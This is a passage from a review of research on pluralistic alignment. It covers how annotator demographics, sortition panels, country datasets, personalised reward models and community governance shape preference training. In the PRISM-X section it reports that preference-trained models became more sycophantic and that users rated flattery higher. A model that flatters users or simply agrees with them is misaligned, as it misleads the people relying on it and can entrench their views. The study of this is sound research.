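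Averaging beat majority voting here because there was often no majority. Both methods leave one label per answer, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference. With two or three raters and a five-point scale, two people who disagree are always tied, and three people can give three different ratings. The researchers broke ties at random, so their majority vote was often a random pick, and it did only slightly better than picking at random every time.

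Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, with a third of the labels. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But averaging is also the standard way to reduce noise. If three people try to report the same thing and each makes random errors, their average is usually more accurate than a single report. Averaging also discards the information about who disagreed. The result is a good reason not to throw ratings away, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement came from differences in values or from carelessness.

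The researchers used the same toxicity ratings to compare rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The yes-or-no version dropped every neutral rating, so it too had less data.

All seven models were versions with their safety restrictions removed, which left a lot of toxicity for training to reduce. Two of them scored about 24% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing. Commercial models are far more capable and start out much less toxic, so the same change of annotators would probably affect their toxicity scores less.

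### Letting different people pick the model

PRISM tested, without any training, what would happen if a small group chose one language model for everyone. Its annotators had already rated answers from 21 models. Each round of the experiment took a sample of annotators, found the model they rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited a larger population. The two measures were the model's average rating and how often people chose its answer as the best in the opening turn of a conversation.

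Some samples contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the representative UK or US sample. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old. The researchers repeated the draws many times because one sample might give a good result by chance.

Models chosen by smaller samples of people were more likely to suit the population badly. When a sample was restricted to one group, the chosen model tended to be worse for the people left out. In the United States, a model chosen by 100 men was also worse for the population as a whole than one chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. For any target level of satisfaction, the model chosen by a representative sample was at least as likely to reach it.

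Samples of 100 white Americans were an exception. They appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative samples did, but non-white people were worse off. Because white people are most of the population, their ratings largely determine its average, and a developer who looked only at that average would prefer the all-white panel.

No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. The most popular model in the US data was people's first choice 45% of the time when it was one of the four options. Picking at random would give 25%, so the model was well liked, but people preferred another answer more often than not.

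These results depend on few people. The US sample has 230 members, roughly half of them men, so separate draws of 100 men contain many of the same individuals. Rankings also change a lot by chance. In repeated random samples of 100 people, each of the top ten models was the group's favorite roughly equally often. One Llama model fell seven places when only annotators from Asia counted, but PRISM has just 60 people born there, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

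### A panel drawn by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by *sortition*, a lottery that must produce a group resembling the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies this to training, with PRISM's annotators as the pool and American adults as the public. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel must be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of Americans must fill 18% to 22% of the places.
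2. An algorithm called LEXIMIN finds panels of 145 people that meet all the quotas, and builds a lottery over them. It gives the person least likely to be picked the best chance it can, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. The quotas could not be met with a larger panel.
3. The lottery gives each annotator $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of being on the panel. These probabilities add up to 145, so across the 1,394 annotators they average about 10%. People whose categories are scarce in the pool, compared with the population, have a higher chance.

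The panel can enter training in two ways. For the *hard panel*, the researchers draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons. For the *soft panel*, they keep everyone and weight each person by $\pi_i$. If $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on person $i$'s comparisons and $S$ is the panel drawn, the two training losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

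The lottery puts person $i$ on the panel $S$ with probability $\pi_i$, so the hard loss averaged over all possible panels equals the soft loss. In the soft panel, someone with a 50% chance of selection counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Both methods use each person's average loss, so people who label more examples get no extra weight.

The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes on these panels, on the unweighted full pool, and on PRISM's own representative US sample. To compare the results they used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers, five times per question. These are the results for the largest size, with 8 billion parameters:

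| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Other models beaten, on average (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Head to head, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time and the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the full pool's only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same at all three sizes.

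The hard panel's lead probably comes mostly from something other than the demographic balance the researchers credit, such as the particular 145 people drawn or the size of their dataset. Balance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two panels, because they are balanced in the same way and have, on average, the same objective. If balance were the main cause, the soft panel should have gained much more than two points over an even split.

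Dataset size could plausibly explain the differences. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with smaller datasets made more passes over their data, and the models that made more passes did better. Training on the hard panel's comparisons changed the model's parameters more than training on the full pool's did, so the researchers shortened it until the changes matched. The ranking held, with slightly smaller gaps, but the shortened run still made about 12 passes over the hard panel's comparisons. Training a model in the same way on comparisons from a random panel of 145 people would have separated the effect of balance from that of size. The researchers report no such panel, and they drew only one balanced panel.

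The soft panel's small gain also has two possible causes. The full-pool model counts every comparison equally, so people who made more comparisons have more influence on it. The soft panel instead counts people by their weights, however many comparisons they made. That change alone might have produced the gain, without any demographic weighting.

The panel is also an odd choice for testing American values, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US group. The researchers matched American proportions of age, religion and so on using people from any country. This mostly foreign panel beat the sample made up entirely of Americans. Either nationality matters little to these 75 principles, or the rankings partly measure something other than values. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers started from models that had never been trained to hold a conversation, and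 GPT-5.2 may have favored the models that had learned to answer more clearly.

### Countries as the category

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, a dataset that changes the mix of people by country without using hired annotators. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which contains interviews with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. The researchers picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the country's population by sex, age and education together.

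The dataset uses only survey questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and leaves out questions about facts and personal habits. A language model used each respondent's survey answers and demographic profile to generate a situation in which that person might ask an AI for advice. It then wrote one reply that agreed with the person's answers and one that contradicted them. A second step expanded both replies into the style of a chatbot. This produced several hundred thousand comparisons in which no human chose between the replies.

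Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these on 900 dilemmas about nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy, and compared the models' average positions with each country's scores in an older study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant.

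The survey answers seem to have contributed to the reduction in error. For India, the researchers made a second dataset from invented personas instead of survey respondents. It reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of PLURAL comparisons.

People in three of the countries then compared the trained and untrained models' answers. They chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the two models differed most. They also asked which answer was more typical of the country, which may not be the answer a person wants from a chatbot.

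The five countries' profiles differ widely, but the models trained for them with DPO kept only about 18% of that variation. Training them to imitate the preferred replies instead kept 30%. So part of the improvement probably came from a shift that all five models shared. If the untrained model is too sceptical of hierarchy for all five countries, data from any one of them could bring it closer to the other four. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would show how much of the gain is specific to its own country.

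Country is still informative in the survey data. A simple classifier picked the right country out of five 89% of the time from a respondent's answers to all the retained questions, and 78% of the time from the generated comparisons. This is compatible with Meta's survey, in which nearly all the variation in chatbot preferences lay within countries. A classifier can identify where someone lives by adding up many small national differences, even when each is much smaller than the disagreement inside a country. Meta also asked which answer people wanted from a chatbot, not what they valued.

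An average can hide the people a national model serves badly. Wu and Bodhwani recommend keeping individual respondents' records wherever privacy permits, so that researchers can test whether a model that does well for a country as a whole also does well for groups within it. PLURAL keeps these records, so researchers could check whether the Indian model is as close to Indian women as to Indian men.

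The pipeline reproduces whatever respondents believe. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains a persuasive argument for that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide when a model should express such a view, and warn that a model that treats each user as holding their country's typical opinions may be stereotyping them.

### Neutral conversations and national leanings

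PLURAL deliberately puts values into the training data. Ordinary comparisons might also carry unintended national leanings, for instance if British annotators preferred a style of answer that language models associate with British opinions. Two researchers at Stanford looked for this in PRISM. They used only conversations in which annotators could talk about anything, and these mostly concerned everyday tasks. From these conversations, they took about 600 comparisons each from the United States, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They trained a copy of a small Qwen model on each country's comparisons with DPO, then gave all four copies survey questions on politics and society.

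The models did not acquire their annotators' opinions. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. On average, the American and British models were therefore slightly closer to their own countries than to the others, and the Chilean and Mexican models were slightly further from theirs, but none of these differences was statistically reliable.

The American and British models differed slightly in style, with reliable differences in only three of 22 features. For example, the American model used more colons and the British model more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features to guess which model had written a text was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American."

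The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and a few hundred comparisons per country, so it could have missed a modest effect. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that choices among nearly identical items can pass on a preference. In that study, a model that preferred owls chose among eight almost indistinguishable versions of each photograph. A second model trained on its selections came to favour owls more strongly, though the photographs and captions were otherwise the same as in the comparison data. But both models started from the same parameters, whereas annotators share no parameters with the model that learns from them, so this result is a weak reason to expect the same from people.

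### Demographic categories as causes

A developer who changes the mix of annotators needs to know whether new people from the same categories would change the model in the same way. None of the training experiments tested this, because each used only one set of people per category. The developer does not need to know whether gender or ethnicity itself causes differences in judgment, because a category that reliably goes with certain politics, or with a habit of giving high ratings, is still useful for recruitment.

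Changing the mix of annotators can also change the prompts a model is trained on. PRISM's annotators wrote their own prompts, and different groups raised different subjects. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. Models trained on data from PRISM's older and younger annotators would therefore differ partly because their training prompts differed.

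Ali and colleagues avoided that by giving everyone answers from the same pool, but their comparisons mix categories in another way. Nearly half of their participants lived in Germany, while the Black participants probably lived mostly in the United States. The two sets of ratings behind the ethnicity result may therefore also differ by country, politics and age. They held these constant when analysing the ratings, but do not report doing so when training the models.

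Some differences between annotators that matter to a model may not follow demographic lines. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators into three clusters by how they judged whether tweets were sexist. Among the English-language annotators, 174 men and 174 women, cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The paper cites an earlier estimate that demographic characteristics explain about 8% of the variation in such labels. A sample of 348 people could miss a weak association, but the clusters clearly did not just separate men from women.

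So the evidence that demographic categories have a causal effect is stronger for ratings than for trained models. Researchers could improve the evidence for models without collecting new data. They could divide the 1,095 participants into many random pairs of groups, matched in size to the Black and white groups, then train a small model on each group and measure how much the two models in each pair differ. If random pairs often differed by at least 0.046 in emotional awareness, the ethnicity result could easily be due to chance, but if they almost never did, the test would show that recruiting by ethnicity has a measurable effect on the model. The same test would work for the lottery, using random panels of 145 instead of random pairs.

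## Learning from individuals instead of demographic groups

In the experiments on within-group disagreement, annotator identifiers predicted people's ratings better than demographic labels did. A developer can therefore give the reward model information about each person instead of demographic categories.

### A score for each person

The usual formula needs only one change. The reward gets an index $i$ for the person who is judging:

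$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)$$

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people provide. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses data from 1,287 of PRISM's annotators, who average six conversations each. Its other dataset, of Reddit post summaries, has about 3,750 comparisons per person but only 40 people.

Most methods therefore share what they learn across people. One design describes every answer by the same set of features, $f(x,y)$, and gives each person their own weights:

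$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot f(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,f_k(x,y)$$

Suppose Ana and Bea are both 34-year-old white women with university degrees who live in Leeds. The features are warmth and brevity. Ana's weights are 1 for warmth and 0.5 for brevity, and Bea's are 0.25 and 1.5.

| | Warmth | Brevity | Ana's reward | Bea's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Blunt answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |

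Ana chooses the warm answer 82% of the time and Bea 27%. A model given only their demographic categories must make the same prediction for both. If each supplies half of the comparisons, the model learns a rate of 54% and favours the warm answer for both women. This matches their choices 54% of the time. With personal weights, it would favour the warm answer for Ana and the blunt one for Bea, and match 77% of their choices.

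In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learned the features and the weights together from comparisons labelled with annotator identifiers, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, perhaps 32 numbers, to a few of that person's choices.

To test this, the researchers simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new simulated person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to the new person did not help either, which suggests that a model trained without identifiers doesn't learn the features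 on which people differ.

The simulated people chose by a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes, so this test favoured the method. In a harder test, released reward models stood in for people, and the method equalled or beat a pooled reward model in most cases. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which independently proposed the same design, did use human evaluators, but they were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT.

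### More people or more comparisons each

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to spend a fixed budget of comparisons. Suppose $m$ annotators judge $n$ pairs each. For a given model, the researchers bound the difference between its average loss on these data and its average loss across the whole population. When $m$ is large, the bound is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

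$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from the same people reduces only the part of the bound that comes from $V_{\text{within}}$. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 people who judge 10 pairs each give a bound about a third as large as 100 people who judge 100 pairs each.

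The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. But then no two judgments would share an annotator identifier, and the developer could not learn any individual's weights. A person-specific reward model therefore needs many annotators and several comparisons from each.

### Hidden types inferred from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the fixed index with a hidden description of the person, $z$:

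$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

An encoder reads several comparisons by the same person and produces a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model then scores new answers using a value of $z$ drawn from that distribution. The encoder and reward model are trained together, with a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a standard prior. The method needs no demographic data, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person. MaxMin-RLHF also relies on people's choices, but it sorts annotators into a fixed number of clusters, while $z$ can vary continuously.

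The researchers tested the method on simulated users. In one dataset, half always preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two types agreed. A pooled reward model based on GPT-2 correctly predicted 49.8% of the choices, as expected when the types always disagree, and the new method predicted 74.8%. With four types, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. Real people are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the smaller gain with four types suggests that the method has more difficulty when users don't.

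The encoder needs a new user's answers to some questions as input. Poddar and colleagues suggest asking two to eight, and their program can choose the pairs whose answers would be most informative about $z$. In simulated robot tasks, choosing pairs this way halved the number of questions needed.

Training can also fail when each annotator provides too few comparisons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model may then learn to ignore $z$, the encoder's representation of the annotator, and so become a pooled reward model again. To prevent this, they pair each annotator with a fictional one whose choices are all reversed, and train the encoder to represent the two as mirror images.

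Simulated users are common in this field. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on three widely used benchmarks, all of which consist of constructed or simulated users. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements limited feedback by guessing labels for answers a person has not judged. Its data include real choices from Reddit and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It had higher average accuracy than seven other methods for both familiar and new users.

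### Predicted juries and decisions for everyone

Choosing which annotators count at the moment of prediction, after training is over, goes back to Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*. They worked with toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments by 17,280 people. Their system decides on a new comment in four steps:

1. A site's moderators specify a jury, such as six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
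2. The program draws 12 annotators who fit the description.
3. A model predicts how each of the 12 would rate the comment, using the text, the annotator's identifier and the annotator's demographic categories, and the program averages the predictions.
4. The program repeats this with many other juries of the same composition and takes the median result.

Demographic categories determine who can sit on the jury, but the model predicts each juror's rating individually. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points. A version given only annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and an ordinary model with no information about annotators by 0.90. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 with the ordinary model to 0.65. Some of the gain from identifying individual annotators may reflect how they tend to use the scale.

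Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system makes the choice of jurors visible, but whoever runs it still makes that choice, and the jurors never see the comments it classifies.

A jury also addresses the objection to personal rewards that some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A site either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot needs one policy on requests for help with a weapon, whatever the user would prefer. Gârbacea, who favours personal over aggregated preferences, proposes "bounded personalization", in which models adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply to all. People also disagree about where to set those limits, so a developer who personalises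 tone and detail still needs an aggregation rule for shared decisions. Wu and Bodhwani add that accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population.

### Value profiles in plain language

Personal weights and hidden types are lists of numbers that a user cannot easily read or correct. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used that description to predict the person's other ratings.

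The researchers compared descriptions of a person by how much each one reduced the prediction loss:

$$\text{information} = \text{loss with no description} - \text{loss with the description}$$

They trained on half of the annotators and tested on the other half, so the second model was tested only on people who were not in its training data. On four large datasets, past ratings were the most informative, and profiles kept more than 70% of that information. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, the Pew survey data, where they were more informative than profiles because political affiliation predicts political opinions well.

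This comparison gives profiles an advantage, because they draw on the person's own judgments of similar items. The annotators had also supplied many such judgments, about 400 each in the safety data and 73 in OpinionQA. A new chatbot user has supplied none, but could fill in a demographic form in a minute. Where the researchers had both profiles and demographics, using them together generally worked best.

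Most of the datasets consist of ratings or survey answers. PRISM is the only one with preferences between chatbot responses, and the researchers consider it too small for confident comparisons.

A written profile is easier for a user to check than a list of weights, but also easier for anyone else to read. Leaving out demographic labels does not solve the privacy problem. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) points out that a system can infer traits a person never declared, such as political interests from viewing habits, and then reveal them to others through its personalised answers.

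Sorensen and colleagues propose grouping people by value profile as one protection, because the system stores only which of a few shared descriptions fits a person best. On the safety data and OpinionQA, eight such groups predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did. On hate speech and moral judgments, the groups kept much less of the information. In general, the profile groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

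### PRISM-X

Whether real users notice any of this is a separate question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models' scores for personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and argues that, ideally, the person an answer is meant for should judge it. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran an experiment of that kind. They brought back 530 PRISM annotators from 52 countries, two years after these people had supplied their preferences, and had them compare four models:

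- The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on all the PRISM preferences together.
- The personalised model learned from the same preferences, with a code for each annotator.
- The prompted model was an untrained Llama with a description of the user in its prompt. For some people this contained only demographics, and for others it also included a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o. Half of the participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and half a 70-billion one.

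In the personalised model, each person's code is a set of ten learned "soft tokens", strings of numbers placed before the prompt as if they were words. The code $e_i$ is a weighted mix of components $v_k$ that everyone shares:

$$e_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,v_k$$

This is close to the design with shared features and personal weights, except that the weights shape the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The training loss for each comparison is

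$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\ell(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0)$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $e_0$ is a generic code shared by all and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A user with no history gets the generic code.

Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw an answer from each of four models without knowing which was which, and chose the best answer. After talking with all four models for at least two minutes, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

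| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating relative to base | Weekly price relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on the pooled preferences. Personal codes added a statistically significant 1.5 points out of 100, but the models with and without them did not differ significantly in the final rankings. The test was favourable to personalisation because the participants were the same people whose preferences the model had learned. New users would get the generic code, without this extra benefit.

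The small difference has at least two possible explanations. PRISM has few conversations per person, so the codes may be poor. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people return to the same subjects and style, so the pooled model can predict from a prompt what sort of answer its writer will like. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of their ideal AI still fitted.

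Participants rated the version prompted with demographics lowest, at 52 on average, compared with 59 for the version with a summary and 65 for the personalised model. The base model also averaged about 59, so the demographic version seems to account for nearly all of the gap between the prompted model and the base model. Part of that gap reflects the demographic version's shorter answers, and larger commercial models may use such descriptions better.

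Length affected the other results too. The two trained models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

### Agreement that users reward

A model that learns what one person likes may learn to repeat that person's opinions. In PRISM-X, an automated judge scored the trained models half a point higher than the others on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). They also acted more like a friend than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings for both traits. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, after controlling for length and the other traits.

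Kirk and colleagues grouped the personalised and pooled models together in this analysis, so it shows a risk of preference training in general but does not show that personal codes make it worse. They could for people who consistently choose agreeable answers, because those people's codes would lead the model to agree more. The experiment was also too short to show whether anyone's views hardened. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles and locking in existing values among the dangers of personalisation, but considers them manageable within shared limits.

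On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 to methods that learn about them from explicit judgments or stated preferences. They gave an average of 53 to methods that infer their preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### Simulated users in the same experiment

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and statements about their values and ideal AI. GPT-4o ranked the conversations the real person had held in one version, and held its own conversations first in the other.

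Both versions came close to the overall human results, although the one given the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. This is a modest success, since there were only four models to rank. The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. They identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% from their own simulated ones, against 25% by chance. A participant's own ratings matched their top-ranked model 69% of the time.

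The simulated users also behaved differently from people. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. When asked to discuss something controversial or personal, simulated users tended to choose subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. Simulated users were far more agreeable than real ones, and the models they talked to became more sycophantic.

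These errors are a problem for the many personalisation studies that rely on simulated users. Such a study may rank methods correctly overall, but it is poor evidence that a method has learned what a particular person wants. But GPT-4o with a written profile is a simple simulator, and newer ones may do better.

### Demographic categories with variety inside them

Some researchers keep demographic categories but stop treating each group as a single point of view. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a model built from many small networks called "experts". The model combines the text with learned codes for the annotator and each of their demographic categories. A gate then picks the two or three experts that will predict the rating. It can pick different experts for two women of the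 same age, or a shared expert for people from different groups.

The researchers tested it on ratings in five datasets. On toxicity ratings, it had the lowest average error in every demographic group, ahead of jury learning, which uses the same kinds of information. It also did well on offensiveness and on conversations between doctors and patients. On the DICES-350 safety ratings, where demographics predict little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

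DEM-MoE receives annotator identifiers, and in four of the datasets at least 85% of the test annotators also appeared in training, so its success there could come largely from learning how individual annotators rate. In the toxicity data, only 40% of the test annotators appeared in training. The strong result on that dataset is some evidence that demographic categories help with new annotators, although it is also by far the largest dataset.

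Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use categories without any data on individuals. Their aim is to predict how a country's population will answer a survey question:

1. A language model selects the categories that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and it may add education, religion or ethnicity.
2. The program forms every combination of these categories, and the language model removes implausible ones.
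3. For each remaining group, the language model writes a typical member and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A language model predicts the probability of each survey answer from each perspective, and the program averages these predictions.

If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and $m_g$ perspectives, the predicted share of people who choose option $o$ is

$$P(o) = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{j=1}^{m_g} P_{gj}(o)$$

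The predictions were closer to the real answers than those of Modular Pluralism, which uses one language model for each broad community. Across 28,763 combinations of country and question, the improvement ranged from 13% to 25%, depending on the language model. Much of the accuracy came from the variety inside groups. When the researchers generated only one perspective per group, the distance from real subgroups' answers rose from 0.267 to 0.381, where 0 is a perfect match.

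The demographic categories probably contribute something beyond spreading the predictions over more options, which by itself improves the match wherever opinion is divided. Predictions stayed concentrated on questions where most people agreed, and removing the demographic descriptions while keeping several viewpoints generally made the results worse. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by population. The program calculates the population weights by multiplying the shares for separate categories, as if age and religion were unrelated, and its predictions were also less accurate for groups with larger weights.

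The language model invents the perspectives, so they may repeat stereotypes even when the averages are close. Wu and colleagues warn against using the predictions in place of surveys or consultation with the people concerned. The method also predicts people's opinions, not which chatbot answers they prefer, so a developer training a reward model would still have to collect those preferences from people.

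## Data collection governed by communities

Developers who collect preference data usually choose the questions, the categories and how the data will be used, while annotators only make the judgments. In *community-governed collection*, the people concerned also make some of these choices. Whether they have a right to do so depends on what purpose annotators are meant to serve.

### What annotators are for

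*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. Under *evidence*, they tell the developer something it does not know about the facts or about what a community believes. Under *authority*, they settle the matter, and the developer has a reason to follow them even if it thinks they are wrong, because of whom they represent.

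Suppose a developer asks annotators whether a chatbot should tell a certain joke about immigrants. The role it has in mind affects whom it should recruit:

| Role | What a good answer reflects | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would have decided | People who judge as the developer does |
| Evidence about facts | Whether the joke does harm | People with relevant knowledge or experience |
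| Evidence about a community | What the community thinks of the joke | A sample in proportion to the community |
| Authority | What the public's representatives decide | A random or representative sample |

A team of only men in their twenties is no problem when annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgments, as long as the team reproduces them. When annotators are meant to provide evidence, leaving out immigrants makes the answer less reliable, because they may notice harms that others miss. Coyne adds that leaving a group out can also wrong its members, for instance by denying them credibility. But the developer still decides what to do with the evidence, and could replace the annotators if it found a better source.

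Representation gives people a right to share in the decision only when annotators are treated as having the authority to decide. That authority rests on their being a fair selection of the public. A developer that leaves out people over 60 takes away their share of the decision, even if including them would not have changed the model.

Random or representative selection is not enough to create this authority. Coyne argues that the developer probably also has to consent to it, as a government does when it sets up an independent agency. Annotators do not have this authority if the developer can overrule them at will.

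OpenAI screened the InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers, which fits Coyne's category of extension. Anthropic initially relied on the wisdom of the crowd, which fits the category of evidence. Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but this seems to overstate the jurors' power, since moderators choose them and a program predicts their votes.

The roles also call for different quality checks. When annotators extend the developer's judgment, it is sensible to check whether they agree with the developer's labels and with one another. Agreement among annotators is also a sensible check when they report facts. Neither check is fair for representatives, who may have good reason to disagree with the developer and with one another.

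Coyne recommends community authority for only some decisions. On this view, a company may set its product's tone because it has a legitimate interest in how the product talks. Nobody has a right to have the nervous presenter answered warmly, although the company may want to know what its customers like. Whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy is different, because the answer affects the public and reasonable people disagree about it.

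### Degrees of control

A project can give a community some powers over data collection without giving it others. Members may only give judgments, or they may also propose the questions or rules, define who belongs to the community and what the labels mean, settle disputes, or own the data and license its use.

Wu and Bodhwani note that a community may rest on shared practices, norms or self-selection. Members of an online forum, for example, chose to join it and can argue about its rules. Such a community differs from a demographic category like people aged 18 to 30, which nobody chooses to join and which has no procedure for making decisions.

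### Votes taken from Reddit

Developers can learn from a community without giving it any control. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) chose 187 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) on science, finance, history, politics and gender, and took the forums' posts and votes from a public archive.

The researchers turned votes into comparisons by treating a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it had at least twice as many upvotes. The preferred comment had to be the later one because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. This gave about 1.4 million training pairs. They then put the subreddit's name before each prompt and trained a Llama 2 model with DPO, so that the same question could get different answers for different subreddits.

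Training with subreddit names changed the model's behaviour. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of a model trained without the names 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the topic. When the researchers gave the model a random subreddit's name, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons against the answers it gave with the correct name. The names therefore gave the model some information about each forum and did not just make the prompt longer.

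People saw a smaller difference, preferring the community model's answers 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%; the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%). Fluency may explain part of the overall gap, because annotators marked 14.2% of the community model's answers as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% of the other model's.

These judges were not necessarily members of the subreddits, because the researchers could not recruit enough people from each one. They looked instead for similar people, such as women who used Reddit for r/AskWomen, and asked which answer would get more upvotes. Only 58% of the judges used the forum at least occasionally, so the test measured what outsiders and occasional visitors thought a community would like.

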